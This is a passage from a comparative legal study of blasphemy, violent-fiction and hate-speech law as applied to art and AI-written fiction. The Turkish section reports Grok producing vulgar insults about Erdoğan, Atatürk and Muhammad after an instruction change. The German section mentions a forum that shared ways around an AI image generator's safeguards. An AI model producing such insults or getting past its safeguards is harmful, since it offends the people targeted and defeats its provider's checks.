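### The European Court from 1994 to 2022

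The Danish government could defend its law under the European Convention because the European Court of Human Rights gives states an especially wide margin of appreciation, or discretion, on religion. The leading case is *Otto-Preminger-Institut v Austria* (1994). An arts cinema in Innsbruck had advertised late-night showings of a film, closed to anyone under 17. The film was based on Oskar Panizza's play *The Council of Love*, in which a senile God has the Devil punish humanity with syphilis. The Catholic diocese complained, and the authorities seized the film before the first public showing and later confiscated it.

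The Court ruled six to three that there was no violation. It held that states may protect believers' religious feelings, and that speakers have a duty to avoid expressions "gratuitously offensive" to others. It also gave weight to the Tyrol's Catholic majority. The dissenters pointed out that only paying adults who had been able to read about the film's subject beforehand would have seen the film. The majority thought the advertising had made the showing public enough to offend.

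*Wingrove v United Kingdom* (1996) concerned an 18-minute video of Saint Teresa's erotic visions of Christ. The British film classification board had refused to certify the video because it would probably break the blasphemy law. The Court acknowledged that such laws were becoming rare in Europe and that the English law protected only Christianity, but it again found no violation. The board passed the video in 2012, four years after Parliament abolished the offence.

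*E.S. v Austria* (2018) concerned remarks made at seminars on Islam rather than a work of art. Austrian courts fined a speaker €480 for suggesting that Muhammad was a paedophile. The European Court of Human Rights accepted their finding that this was an abusive attack that lacked a sufficient factual basis and could threaten religious peace.

Four years later, in *Rabczewska v Poland* (2022), the Court found by six votes to one that Poland had violated the rights of the pop star Dorota Rabczewska, known as Doda. She had told an interviewer that the Bible's authors were drunk on wine and smoking "some weed", and Polish courts had fined her 5,000 zlotys for offending religious feelings. Those courts had not considered her flippant tone or the setting, or shown that the remark could stir up hatred or disturb religious peace. The Polish offence also did not require any threat to public order.

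The Court's principles did not change between these cases. It still accepts that a state may punish gratuitous attacks on what believers revere, and *Otto-Preminger-Institut*, the precedent closest to the novelist's chapter, remains good law. But the Court now examines convictions more closely, and national courts have to explain, from the context, why particular words threatened religious peace. This requirement helps a satirist who can afford years of appeals, but it does little to stop a government from passing a new law. The Danish bill, published a year after *Rabczewska*, cites *Wingrove* but does not mention the Polish case in its discussion of the Convention.

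### Paragraph 48 of General Comment No. 34

The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 34 (paragraph 48) rules out blasphemy laws, with a narrow exception for incitement. A ban that fits the exception may not favour one religion over another, or believers over non-believers. Nor may a state use it to punish criticism of religious leaders or comment on religious doctrine.

Section 295-C fails paragraph 48 by its wording, since it protects the prophet of only one religion. The English law that the European Court let stand in *Wingrove* would fail for the same reason. India's section protects all religions alike, but it punishes insult even where nobody incites hatred, so it would fail too. Pakistan, India, Nigeria and Turkey have all joined the Covenant, but none has changed its law to fit paragraph 48.

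### Two prosecutions of artists

Yahaya Sharif-Aminu, a Sufi singer from Kano State in northern Nigeria, shared lyrics on WhatsApp in early 2020. A mob burned down the singer's family home that March, and in August a sharia court sentenced Sharif-Aminu, who had no lawyer, to death for insulting Muhammad. A higher court overturned the conviction in January 2021 because the trial procedure was flawed, but ordered a new trial. Sharif-Aminu then asked the Supreme Court to strike down the blasphemy law itself, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Je Suis Yahaya*.

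In April 2025 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled that Kano's blasphemy provisions conflict with Nigeria's international obligations, according to *Blasphemy laws*, a report by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). Nigeria's Supreme Court first heard the singer Yahaya Sharif-Aminu's appeal that September, and a lawyer for Kano State told reporters afterwards that if the state won, "we will execute him publicly". The court postponed the case indefinitely on 25 June 2026, according to ADF International's *Yahaya Sharif-Aminu challenges Blasphemy Laws at the Supreme Court of Nigeria*. ADF International supports the appeal, but Christianity Daily's *US Presses Nigeria to Free Muslim Singer and Repeal Blasphemy Laws* also reported in November 2026 that he was still in prison and that no new hearing date had been set. An execution is unlikely because Nigeria almost never carries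 out death sentences, but Sharif-Aminu has spent more than six years in custody without a valid conviction.

In June 2025, the Turkish satirical magazine *LeMan* printed a cartoon by Doğan Pehlevan in which two men named Muhammad and Moses greet each other above a bombed city. Officials said it showed the Prophet. The magazine said the men were victims of the war in Gaza, as Stockholm Center for Freedom's *LeMan cartoonist gets suspended sentence for insulting Erdoğan* (2026) reports. Protesters attacked a bar the staff used. A court then jailed Pehlevan and three colleagues on suspicion of "publicly demeaning religious values", according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' profile *Doğan Pehlevan*.

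Prosecutors later replaced that accusation with a more serious one, inciting hatred and hostility, which carries a sentence of one to three years instead of six months to one year. Pehlevan spent more than four months in detention. Six people are on trial, and on 13 October 2026 the court adjourned the case to 2 February 2027, as Cartooning for Peace's *Alerte Turquie* (2026) reports. A week earlier, another court had given Pehlevan a suspended sentence of 11 months and 20 days for insulting the president in posts from an account the cartoonist denies owning.

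Courts also apply the lesser offence. In September 2026 an Istanbul court sentenced the comedian Deniz Göktaş to seven months and 15 days for insulting religious values, on top of a longer term for insulting the president (Bianet's *Court orders comedian Deniz Göktaş’s release after sentences for ‘insulting’ Erdoğan* (2026)).

### The Turkish order against Grok

Turkey has also applied these laws to a chatbot. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X, where it replies to users in public posts. In early July 2025 xAI changed Grok's standing instructions, reportedly allowing politically incorrect statements if Grok could argue for them. Grok then gave Turkish users vulgar answers about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and the Prophet Muhammad.

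On 9 July the chief prosecutor in Ankara announced an investigation into insults to the president, to Atatürk and to religious values. The Cyprus Mail gives the maximum penalty as four years in prison. The prosecutor also applied for restrictions under Turkey's internet law, citing a threat to public order (Daily Sabah). The same day, the Ankara 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace ordered about 50 posts blocked and removed. Because the ruling was based on public order, the judge did not have to find that anyone had committed an offence. Press accounts do not give the number of posts that concerned religion.

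The prosecutor's office later said that it had asked for the removal of specific Grok posts and not for a blanket ban, as Middle East Eye's *Turkey blocks Grok content, becoming first country to 'censor' the AI chatbot* reports. The transport minister also said that Turkey had not imposed a total ban but would do so if necessary. The office's first statement said only that it had applied for "an access ban" and that the court had approved it, which could be read as a ban on the whole chatbot. Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses* reported a nationwide ban on the chatbot, and a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Turkey blocks X's Grok chatbot for alleged insults to Erdogan*, called it a ban on access to an AI tool.

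Later events fit the prosecutor's account. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* found the chatbot still accessible in Turkey after the ruling. X deleted some of the posts and hid others from users in Turkey, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account*. The Bianet article also mentions a separate order against Grok as a whole, which it says nobody carried out, so the evidence is not entirely consistent. In September 2025 a court ordered X to block Grok's entire account, and that order has not been enforced either.

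Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* lists an order from February 2025, which predates the July order that many outlets called the first of its kind. It also lists three more orders up to August 2026. These four orders concerned allegations of misconduct involving officials, politicians or public institutions, and none concerned religion. A government can use the same power to remove blasphemous output and output that embarrasses it.

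### The satire under each law

The table has the same columns as the one for obscenity.

| Country | What is punished | How art counts | Who can be punished | Latest leading ruling or case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Defiling the name of Muhammad, even by insinuation | No exemption | Anyone who says, writes or depicts it | Federal Shariat Court (1990), which made death mandatory |
| Nigeria (Kano State) | Insulting Muhammad | No exemption | Anyone subject to the state's sharia code | Sharif-Aminu appeal, postponed in June 2026 |
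| India | Deliberate and malicious insult to a religion | No exemption, but artistic purpose can help disprove malice | Whoever had the intention | Dhoni (2017), on careless insults |
| Turkey | Publicly degrading religious values, if it could disturb the peace | No exemption for art; the code protects criticism | Those who make the insult public | Göktaş (September 2026); *LeMan* trial pending |
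| Germany | Reviling a religion in a way likely to disturb the peace | Courts must weigh artistic freedom | Those who do it publicly or distribute it | Prosecutions are rare |
| Poland | Publicly insulting an object of worship | No exemption | Whoever offends believers' feelings | *Rabczewska* (2022) |
| Denmark | Physical mistreatment of a scripture | Exempt if a minor part of a larger work | Whoever does it publicly or to spread it | Bornholm conviction (May 2025) |
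| England and Wales, Canada | No blasphemy offence since 2008 and 2018 | No exemption needed | Nobody | *Wingrove* (1996), on the old English law |
| United States | No enforceable blasphemy offence | No exemption needed | Nobody | *Burstyn* (1952) |

Japan has no offence of insulting a religion. China has no offence by that name, but Article 250 of its Criminal Law punishes publications that seriously insult ethnic minorities, and this could cover mocking the faith of a mainly Muslim minority.

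Artistic merit matters much less in blasphemy and religious insult law than in obscenity law. No country in the table that still punishes religious insult exempts a satire for its artistic merit. The novelist's legal risk depends instead on the target, the intention, and who sees the text. In Pakistan, a satire of Muhammad is punishable by death, while a satire of another religion's founder would fall under sections with lighter penalties.

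India's requirement of malicious intent is hard to apply to a chatbot. A court would have to decide whose malice counts, and a company whose model writes satire on request would seldom have any. The case would probably depend on the purpose of the novelist who requested the satire.

Turkey, Germany, Poland and Denmark punish public acts or distribution. Grok's replies were public on X, unlike those of most writing assistants. A chapter that a model writes privately for one user would usually fall outside these laws until the novelist published it, although the English and Chinese obscenity rulings on private chats show that a court might interpret publication more broadly. Pakistan's Section 295-C does not require the act to be public. A novelist in Lahore who sent the draft to a friend on WhatsApp would have done the same thing as the student in Punjab who was sentenced to death.

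## Comparing law on violent fiction

Of the four example requests, the graphic battle is the least likely to be a crime. Most governments let adults read or watch fictional violence and use age ratings to protect children. A public or private rating board examines a finished film or game and sets a minimum age, and shops and cinemas turn away younger customers. This method suits violence because a ban broad enough to cover gratuitous gore would also cover Homer's epics, and because the usual worry is about the effect on children, which a rating can address without limiting adults.

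Germany and Switzerland punish extreme depictions of violence. Ratings boards in Australia and the United Kingdom can refuse to rate a film or game, which keeps it off sale even to adults. China has no age ratings for films, so censors cut or reject violence that another country would restrict to adults. Many countries also punish praise for terrorism, including in art.

### Why American law does not treat violence like obscenity

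In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of "violent video games" to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. The law covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being. Its remaining conditions adapted the *Miller* obscenity test to minors. The games industry sued before the law could be enforced, and won in the US Supreme Court in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

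Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, held that obscenity covers only sexual conduct, so borrowing wording from obscenity law did not save the statute. A legislature cannot create a new category of unprotected speech by deciding that its harms outweigh its value. It would need to show a long tradition of restricting such speech, and Scalia found no American tradition of keeping violent stories from children. He cited Grimm's tales, in which doves peck out the eyes of Cinderella's stepsisters, and Hansel and Gretel bake their captor in an oven.

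California argued that games are different because the player takes part in the violence. The majority saw only a difference of degree, reasoning that children had been choosing the plots of adventure books since at least 1969 and that all good literature draws the reader in.

California then had to prove that its law served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. It admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, and relied mainly on studies by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues. The Court found that nearly all this research showed correlation rather than causation, and that the effects were small. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had also testified that the effects were about the same size as those of television violence,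 and that Bugs Bunny cartoons and a picture of a gun had similar effects. California restricted none of these, and it let a child have any restricted game if a parent, aunt or uncle agreed.

The majority also pointed to a milder remedy already in use, the industry's own system, in which the Entertainment Software Rating Board labels games by age and most shops refuse to sell adult titles to children. Justice Breyer, dissenting, noted that about 20% of under-17s could still buy games rated 17 and over. Scalia replied that some gap in compliance is unavoidable.

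The ruling leaves open whether violent games do harm, because the Court found only that California had not proved it. Two of the seven justices who voted against the law, Alito and Roberts, did so because it was imprecisely drafted, and they warned against assuming that a new technology is essentially the same as an old one. A state defending a law on chatbots that write violent stories for children would probably quote that warning, but it would still have to overcome the majority's reasoning. The 2025 *Paxton* ruling on age checks offers the state little help, because it concerned sexual material that is obscene for minors.

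### Germany's ban on glorifying cruelty

Section 131 of Germany's Criminal Code restricts some violent content for adults as well as children. It covers content that describes cruel or otherwise inhuman violence against people or humanlike beings, but only if the description glorifies the violence, plays it down, or presents its cruelty in a way that violates human dignity. Spreading such content, supplying it to anyone under 18, or making or stocking it for either purpose carries up to one year in prison or a fine.

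The section has two written exceptions. One protects reporting on current or historical events, but it would not cover a novel about a real war. The other lets parents decide what their own children see, unless they grossly neglect their duties. A novelist would instead rely on artistic freedom. Courts must weigh that freedom against the protection of minors, as in the *Mutzenbacher* case, and here also against public peace.

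German courts have read the section narrowly since 1992, when the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the seizure of the horror film *The Evil Dead*. The court held that a scene violates human dignity only if it invites the viewer to take part in the horror with approval. Showing violence for its own sake is not enough, since much popular entertainment does that. Heroic killing of the kind normal in action films does not count as glorification either.

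The section still covers fiction and print. A regional court had acquitted three comics publishers because the stories were obvious fantasy, with violence committed by a robot and a two-headed creature. The Federal Court of Justice set the acquittals aside in BGH (1999), holding that purely invented violence can also glorify cruelty. It told the lower court to ask what a sensible reader would take the whole work to express, including how its pictures and text combine. It did not itself decide whether the comics were criminal. The court also doubted whether the publishers could rely on their lawyer's clearance letters, which used the same wording for every issue. A provider that relied on one general legal opinion for everything its model might write would face a similar objection.

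Prosecutors use section 131 far less often than officials use the list of media harmful to minors, which once included *Josefine Mutzenbacher*. A public authority or youth organisation can ask for a work to be listed (BMFSFJ, *Media harmful to minors Indexing*, 2023). Listing a game prevented its open sale to young people, but complete bans were rare and usually involved Nazi symbols (Steininger, *Nilani Möhrle Become Chairwoman of the Review Board of BzKJ*, 2025).

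A listing lapses after 25 years unless the review board renews it. According to the *Jahresstatistik 2025* (2026) of the BzKJ, the federal agency responsible, the public part of the list gained 99 entries in 2025, including renewals: 44 sound recordings, 33 written works, 22 films and no games. Another 597 entries, mostly online services, were added to the unpublished part. The agency removed 155 works from the list. Child sexual abuse material and other illegal pornography were the main grounds for listing, and violence was cited less than a tenth as often.

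Switzerland's law is harsher in some respects. The *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for making or distributing recordings "or other products" that show extreme violence and seriously offend human dignity. It also punishes possession. However, the offence itself includes an exemption for works with reasonable cultural or scientific grounds.

### When a board refuses a rating

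Australia's classification code starts from the principle that adults should be able to read, hear, see and play what they want. But works are "refused classification" if they offend the standards of reasonable adults so badly that no rating fits, or if they promote or instruct in crime or violence. Nobody may sell, hire out, advertise or publicly show a refused film or game, though in most of the country an adult may still own one.

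Australia refused to classify the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* in February 2011. It then had no adult rating for games, so games too violent for a 15-year-old were unavailable to adults too. Four months later, Justice Scalia used the same series in *Brown* as an example of crude entertainment that the Constitution protects as fully as Dante. Australia introduced an adult rating for games in January 2013 and approved *Mortal Kombat*, unchanged, that year. This suggests that the earlier refusal depended more on the lack of an adult rating than on any settled view of what adults should see.

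Australia's adult rating for games still has an upper limit. In January 2015 the board refused to classify *Hotline Miami 2* over a scene of implied sexual violence, although the game reveals the scene to be the shooting of a film. Australian guidelines are stricter about such material in games than in films, partly because the player takes part. The US Supreme Court had rejected that argument. In Germany, some lawyers argue that the player's participation puts games outside section 131, because the section punishes "describing" violence and a player who causes the violence is not watching a description. German courts have still ordered the seizure of violent games.

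In the United Kingdom, the Video Recordings Act 1984 makes it an offence to supply a non-exempt film on disc without a certificate, or to sell one to someone below its certified age. The British Board of Film Classification must pay special regard to harm that a work *may* cause to its likely viewers or, through their behaviour, to society. This standard requires much less proof than *Brown* did. The board refused to certify two versions of the game *Manhunt 2* in 2007, but an appeal tribunal overruled it and the second version went on sale to adults in 2008. A separate body now rates games, and its age limits have been legally binding since 2012.

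### The same battle as prose, film and game

Suppose the novelist's battle scene closely describes a soldier being disembowelled. In Britain, nobody has to submit the novel to a board before selling it. A film of the same scene needs a certificate before it can be sold on disc, and would probably receive an 18. In Australia, a game that rewarded the player for prolonging the soldier's death might be refused classification.

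Prose usually has the most freedom, but some countries have restricted novels. Australia restricts Bret Easton Ellis's *American Psycho* to adults, and shops sell it in sealed plastic. Germany put the novel on its list for several years from 1995. English obscenity law can also cover violence without sex. In a case reported in 1968, prosecutors used it against a company that sold bubble gum with cards showing battles. The High Court accepted that such cards could be obscene if they tended to corrupt the children who bought them.

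A provider whose model produces text, images and video therefore cannot assume that permission for one format extends to the others. The legal categories also fit generated material badly. The British certificate rules cover discs and similar recordings, so they don't apply to a clip that a model sends to one user over the internet. A chatbot that narrates the battle while the user chooses each blow could count as an interactive book or a computer game. Australian law arguably defines computer games broadly enough to include it, and the stricter guidelines for games would then apply even though the chatbot produces only text.

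### Art that praises terrorism

Laws against glorifying terrorism target approval of violence, even when a work shows little violence. For example, the cartoonist Denis Leroy drew the attack on the World Trade Center for *Ekaitza*, a Basque weekly in south-western France. He submitted the drawing on 11 September 2001, and the paper published it two days later. Voorhoof (2009), in *European Court of Human Rights*, translates the caption as "We have all dreamt of it... Hamas did it", a parody of a Sony advertisement. French courts fined Leroy and the paper's publishing director €1,500 each for condoning terrorism.

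In *Affaire Leroy c. France* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the French government's argument that Leroy's cartoon fell outside the Convention's protection altogether. The Court accepted that satire is a form of artistic expression that naturally exaggerates and provokes, but it found no violation of Article 10. Leroy said he had meant to mock American imperialism, but the Court thought the caption's use of "we" and "dreamt" expressed solidarity with the killers. It agreed with the French courts that his intentions were irrelevant to the charge, and noted that he had explained them only afterwards. The date of publication, the tension in the Basque region and the modest fine also supported the Court's finding.

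The evidence that the cartoon could stir up violence was weak. The Court relied on reactions that *Ekaitza* had printed in its next issue, which would be hard to reconcile with the "direct and immediate connection" that the UN Human Rights Committee requires. The Court also quoted a 2005 European treaty on terrorism under which public provocation is an offence only if the speaker intends to incite, yet it upheld a conviction that did not depend on intent.

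France has since moved the offence into its criminal code and raised the maximum penalty to seven years for statements made online. In the United Kingdom, the Terrorism Act 2006 covers glorification if the audience could reasonably infer that they should imitate the conduct. Australia requires its boards to refuse works that advocate terrorism, but exempts depictions that could reasonably be considered mere entertainment or satire.

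An ordinary battle scene does not praise terrorism. The legal risk rises if the scene celebrates a recent attack. Even then, a novelist could argue that the approval belongs to a character. Leroy could not make that argument because his caption was written in the voice of an unnamed "we".

### The battle under each law

| Country | What is punished | How art counts | Who can be punished | Latest leading ruling or case |
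|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing, for violence alone | No exemption needed | Nobody | *Brown* (2011) |
| Germany | Descriptions that glorify or play down cruelty, or violate human dignity | Courts must weigh artistic freedom | Those who spread it, supply it to minors, or make or stock it for either purpose | Federal Court of Justice (1999), on comics |
| United Kingdom | Supplying uncertified discs, or rated films and games to children below the age limit | Boards consider context | Sellers and other suppliers | *Manhunt 2* (2008) |
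| Australia | Selling or showing refused works | Boards must consider artistic merit | Sellers, exhibitors and importers | *Hotline Miami 2* (2015) |
| France | Publicly condoning terrorism | No exemption; satire receives closer scrutiny | Authors and publishers | *Leroy* (2008) |
| China | Publishing or showing works that officials find promote violence | No general exemption | Publishers, studios and online services | Regulators decide, usually without a court |

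A battle scene in prose for adults is legally safe in the first five countries unless it revels in cruelty or praises terrorism. In China, the outcome depends on whether an official thinks the scene promotes violence. The case for a permissive default is therefore stronger for violent scenes than for sexually explicit ones, at least in text.

### What a provider can take from rating systems

For decades, rating boards have described violence by how detailed the injuries are, how often they occur, whether the film shows pain at length, and whether the story justifies what is shown. A provider could write similar distinctions into a model's instructions, so that it writes a battle with little blood for a 13-year-old and the full scene for an adult. That would be more useful than a single rule against "graphic violence", and parents already understand the boards' age bands.

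Through the International Age Rating Coalition, a developer answers one questionnaire about a game or app and receives separate ratings for several regions, each calculated by the local board's standards, so the age limit can vary by region. An AI provider could likewise describe its model's violent content once and apply different age settings by country.

But the questionnaire works because a developer knows what is in a game. A model's output does not exist until somebody asks for it, and may differ greatly from one request to the next. An age rating for a chatbot is therefore a prediction about its behavior, which an update to the model could make wrong. Missing context matters here as it does in obscenity law. A model given only one chapter of a novel cannot take into account that the novel later condemns the slaughter in that chapter.

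Regulators have begun to find ways to act without a finished work to review. Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 covers material that a board *would be likely* to refuse, so nobody has to submit it first. Germany's review board went further in December 2025, when it listed a web page that offered an AI image generator and chatbots. BzKJ (2026) reports that the page's galleries contained sexual abuse images of minors and that users of its forum shared ways around the safeguards. The board also relied on what the generator could still produce, and said nobody could estimate the extent of that potential. The case concerned abuse imagery, which is very different from violent fiction, and the page already displayed illegal pictures. A board that wanted to restrict a violent story generator would have to decide whether the capacity to produce such material is enough when the page displays nothing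 illegal.

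## Comparing hate speech law as applied to art

The fourth novelist wants a monologue by an extremist narrator, such as a man who argues for several pages that an ethnic minority must be driven out of his town. Publishing the speech as a pamphlet could be a crime in most of Europe. Whether it is legal in a novel usually depends on whether the work endorses the hatred or only depicts it. Few statutes state the test in those words, and a good monologue makes it hard to apply, because the narrator usually has to be somewhat persuasive for the book to work.

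### The United States: advocacy and imminent harm

Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to film a rally. The film showed armed, hooded men burning a cross, and Brandenburg warning of "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating political violence. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to do so.

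Sincere endorsement of hatred is lawful in the United States, so courts seldom have to ask whether a novelist shares the narrator's views. It is also very hard to prove that a book incites imminent lawless action, since a person reading alone has time to think.

Under *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), an American city cannot pass a narrower law aimed at hatred alone. Several teenagers had burned a cross inside a Black family's fenced yard. St. Paul charged one of them under an ordinance against symbols, including burning crosses and swastikas, that arouse anger or alarm "on the basis of race, color, creed, religion or gender". Minnesota's highest court had limited the ordinance to "fighting words", which the First Amendment does not protect, but all nine justices still voted to strike it down. Justice Scalia's majority opinion held that even within an unprotected category, a government may not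 single out the messages it dislikes. The city could have charged the teenager under laws against arson, threats or property damage.

When prosecutors offer art as evidence, American courts do consider whether the artist endorses what the work says. At Vonte Skinner's trial for attempted murder in New Jersey, a detective read the jury 13 pages of violent rap lyrics that Skinner had written, some of them years before the shooting. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the jury should not have heard the lyrics, because they had no close connection to the crime. The court noted that nobody would assume Bob Marley had shot a sheriff because he wrote "I Shot the Sheriff."

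### Germany: the purpose of a symbol

Section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code punishes inciting hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or calling for violence against it, in a way likely to disturb the public peace. The maximum is five years in prison. Other subsections cover distributing hateful content and denying, approving or playing down Nazi genocide.

Section 86a of the German Criminal Code forbids using the symbols of banned organisations, above all Nazi ones, regardless of the person's views. The symbols include slogans and greetings, so a model's output can violate the law even if it is only text. In 2024 a court in Halle fined the politician Björn Höcke €13,000 for using "Alles für Deutschland", a slogan of the Nazi stormtroopers.

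Both sections rely on an exception in section 86 for content that serves art, science, teaching, civic education or reporting on history. The exception covers a serious novel in which the narrator shouts a Nazi slogan. It does not cover direct incitement under the first subsection of section 130, so a novelist charged under that subsection would have to rely on the constitution's guarantee of artistic freedom.

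German judges have also narrowed the symbol offence. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice cleared a mail-order trader who sold badges with crossed-out swastikas, because the badges clearly opposed Nazism. Less obvious criticism is riskier. In 2024 a Berlin appeal court found the American writer C. J. Hopkins guilty over posts showing his book cover, on which a swastika appears faintly through a medical mask. He meant to attack pandemic rules as authoritarian.

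For two decades, Germany's exception for art covered films but in practice not video games. A Frankfurt court ruled against Nazi symbols in the shooter *Wolfenstein 3D* in 1998, and the ratings body USK then declined to rate games that contained them. The German edition of *Wolfenstein II* (2017) even removed Hitler's moustache. In August 2018, after prosecutors declined to bring charges over a satirical browser game with a swastika in it, the USK announced that it would consider whether the exception applied to each game. The Criminal Code had not changed, but the authorities now accepted that a game can be art. One of the first games to benefit was *Through the Darkest of Times*, in which the player leads a resistance group in Nazi Berlin.

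### Whose words they are: England, France and Russia

England's Public Order Act 1986 has a section on plays. A person who presents or directs a play with threatening, abusive or insulting words commits an offence if the performance, taken as a whole, is intended or likely to stir up racial hatred. The offence does not cover an actor who only speaks such lines as directed.

French courts had to distinguish a performer from his characters in the case of Orelsan, a rapper whose songs include men who insult and threaten women. Feminist groups complained about lyrics he performed at a Paris concert in 2009, and a trial court gave him a suspended fine of €1,000 for insulting women and inciting violence against them. The Versailles Court of Appeal acquitted him in February 2016. It found that rap is by nature brutal and provocative, that the lyrics were spoken by disillusioned fictional characters,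 and that Orelsan had never claimed in interviews or in court that their violence was legitimate. The judges thought that punishing him would mean censoring any art inspired by a generation's malaise.

The comedian Dieudonné M'Bala M'Bala lost a case that looks similar at first. At a Paris show in December 2008, he invited the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson on stage to receive a prize for being "unfrequentable and insolent". An actor dressed as a concentration camp prisoner, with a yellow star, presented the prize. French courts fined Dieudonné €10,000 for publicly insulting Jews.

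In *M'Bala M'Bala v. France* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights refused to weigh Dieudonné's right to free expression. It relied on Article 17 of the Convention, which denies protection to people who use Convention rights to destroy the rights of others. The Court had declined to apply that article to Leroy's cartoon. The judges found that Dieudonné's sketch had stopped being entertainment and become something like a political rally. They saw no sign that he had distanced himself from his guest, and thought hatred disguised as art could be as dangerous as an open attack.

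The two results are easier to reconcile because Orelsan's characters were fictional, while Faurisson appeared as himself and actually held the views that the prize celebrated. The reasoning in the second case is still open to objection. Under Article 17, a court skips the usual test of whether the penalty was proportionate, so the outcome depends on an early judgment that the art was a pretext. The novelist's narrator is much closer to Orelsan's characters than to Faurisson. But in both cases the judges considered what the artist had said and done outside the work, so a novelist who campaigns against the same minority would have less protection than one who does not.

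In Russia, using invented characters may not protect artists from conviction. In July 2024 a military court sentenced the director Zhenya Berkovich and the playwright Svetlana Petriychuk to six years each for justifying terrorism in *Finist, the Brave Falcon*, a play about Russian women whom Islamist militants recruit online. The play had won national theatre awards, and its makers said they meant it as a warning. An appeal court shortened the sentences by a few months.

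### The song "Kill the Boer" in South Africa

*Dubula ibhunu*, usually translated as "Kill the Boer", is a song from the struggle against apartheid. "Boer" can mean a farmer or an Afrikaner. Julius Malema, leader of the left-wing Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), sings it at rallies and sometimes mimes firing a gun. AfriForum, which campaigns for minority rights and against farm murders, has taken him to court over it twice.

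AfriForum won the first case in 2011, when an equality court banned Malema and the African National Congress, then his party, from singing the song at meetings. The parties settled in 2012, before the appeal was decided, with AfriForum giving up its order and the other side promising to encourage restraint. Malema kept singing it, and in 2020 AfriForum brought a new complaint about seven occasions. It lost in the equality court and again in South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal, in *AfriForum v Economic Freedom Fighters and Others* (2024).

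South Africa's Equality Act bans words based on race or a similar ground that "could reasonably be construed to demonstrate a clear intention" to cause or incite harm and to spread hatred. The ban is a civil rule, and the complainant doesn't have to show that violence followed. Judges ask how a reasonable, well-informed listener would understand the words, and disregard what the speaker privately meant and how the target group took them.

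AfriForum compared the song to a T-shirt from an earlier case that bore the words "kill all whites", with a tiny "s" in front of "kill". The Supreme Court of Appeal had found no context that softened the T-shirt's message, but the song existed long before Malema sang it. An expert on African political song testified that performers and crowds take neither the words nor the shooting gesture literally, and the judges agreed. They also reasoned that listeners at a party rally would know the EFF's platform on land and economic inequality and would hear the song as a provocative way of promoting it.

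AfriForum replied that because the statute uses the word "could", it should be enough that some reasonable people hear a call to murder. The court accepted that some people do hear one, but held that in its full context the song could not *reasonably* be understood that way. It protected the song as political speech and did not use the Equality Act's exemption for genuine artistic creativity. It also did not declare the song lawful for everyone, since AfriForum's own lawyer had conceded that the singer and the circumstances matter.

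Relying on an imagined listener has a weakness, which is that the listener has to know so much. A newcomer who heard only a translation might well understand the song as AfriForum does. The Free Market Foundation, which joined the case to support AfriForum, argued that a political leader deserves stricter scrutiny because followers may act on his words. Malema's prominence instead helped him, because it indicated how his audience would understand him.

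In the latest ruling on the song, on 27 March 2025, the Constitutional Court refused to hear a further appeal because it found no reasonable prospect of success (Qodashe, 2025, *ConCourt dismisses AfriForum's application for leave to appeal 'Kill the boer' ruling*). A Daily Maverick commentary, *High court finding against Malema shines spotlight on inexplicable omission by ConCourt* (2025), criticised the court for leaving the wider dispute over hate speech unresolved.

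Five months later an equality court in Cape Town did find Malema liable for hate speech, over a 2022 rally at which he told supporters never to be "scared to kill". The judge called this "an exhortation to kill" white men involved in a clash at a local school, according to East Coast Radio's *Malema found guilty of hate speech by Equality Court*. EWN's *Equality Court finds Malema guilty of hate speech over rally remarks* reports that the EFF announced an appeal and complained that the court had ignored metaphor and context. But Malema was speaking in his own words about a recent incident, not singing an old song that could carry another meaning.

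At a rally on 31 October 2026, Malema said that the chant "was never meant in a literal sense" and appealed for farm killings to stop (Goni (2026), in *‘We never called for literal killing’*). His explanation cannot determine the outcome of a legal test that disregards private intention, though it may affect how future audiences understand the song.

### The six Rabat factors and the monologue

The Rabat Plan of Action offers courts a more systematic, though non-binding, method. Experts convened by the UN human rights office, OHCHR, adopted it in Morocco in October 2012 to clarify when speech amounts to incitement under Article 20 of the Covenant. The plan, published in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), proposes six factors for deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime. According to ICLRS's one-page summary, *Threshold test* (2022),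 a statement must meet all six.

The first factor is the social and political context when the words appear. A monologue against an invented people in an imagined country threatens nobody. If the monologue named a real minority and came out the week after a mob attacked that minority, the timing would count against the novelist, as it did against Leroy.

Courts then consider the speaker's standing with the audience. A first-time novelist has little, and the narrator has none outside the book. A party leader who published the same chapter would have more.

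The difference between depicting hatred and endorsing it matters most to the question of intent. Article 20 concerns "advocacy" and "incitement", so neither recklessness nor merely circulating hateful material is enough. Media Defence's *Module 6* also stresses this point. A novelist who wants readers to understand or fear a fanatic lacks the necessary intent. National courts do not always accept this defence. The judges in Leroy's case and in South Africa considered what the words conveyed and set aside the author's purpose.

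When courts assess content and form, they look at how direct and provocative the speech is and whether it balances its arguments. These factors seem to count against the monologue, because a convincing fanatic speaks directly and leaves out the other side. But form also includes the monologue's place in a novel, as one character's speech that later chapters may counter.

In OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), extent covers the size of the audience and the means of reaching it. Restricted circulation counts in a work's favour, and a draft on the novelist's laptop has almost no reach. The plan's draft text referred to a "work of art" under this factor, which the final version shortens to "work".

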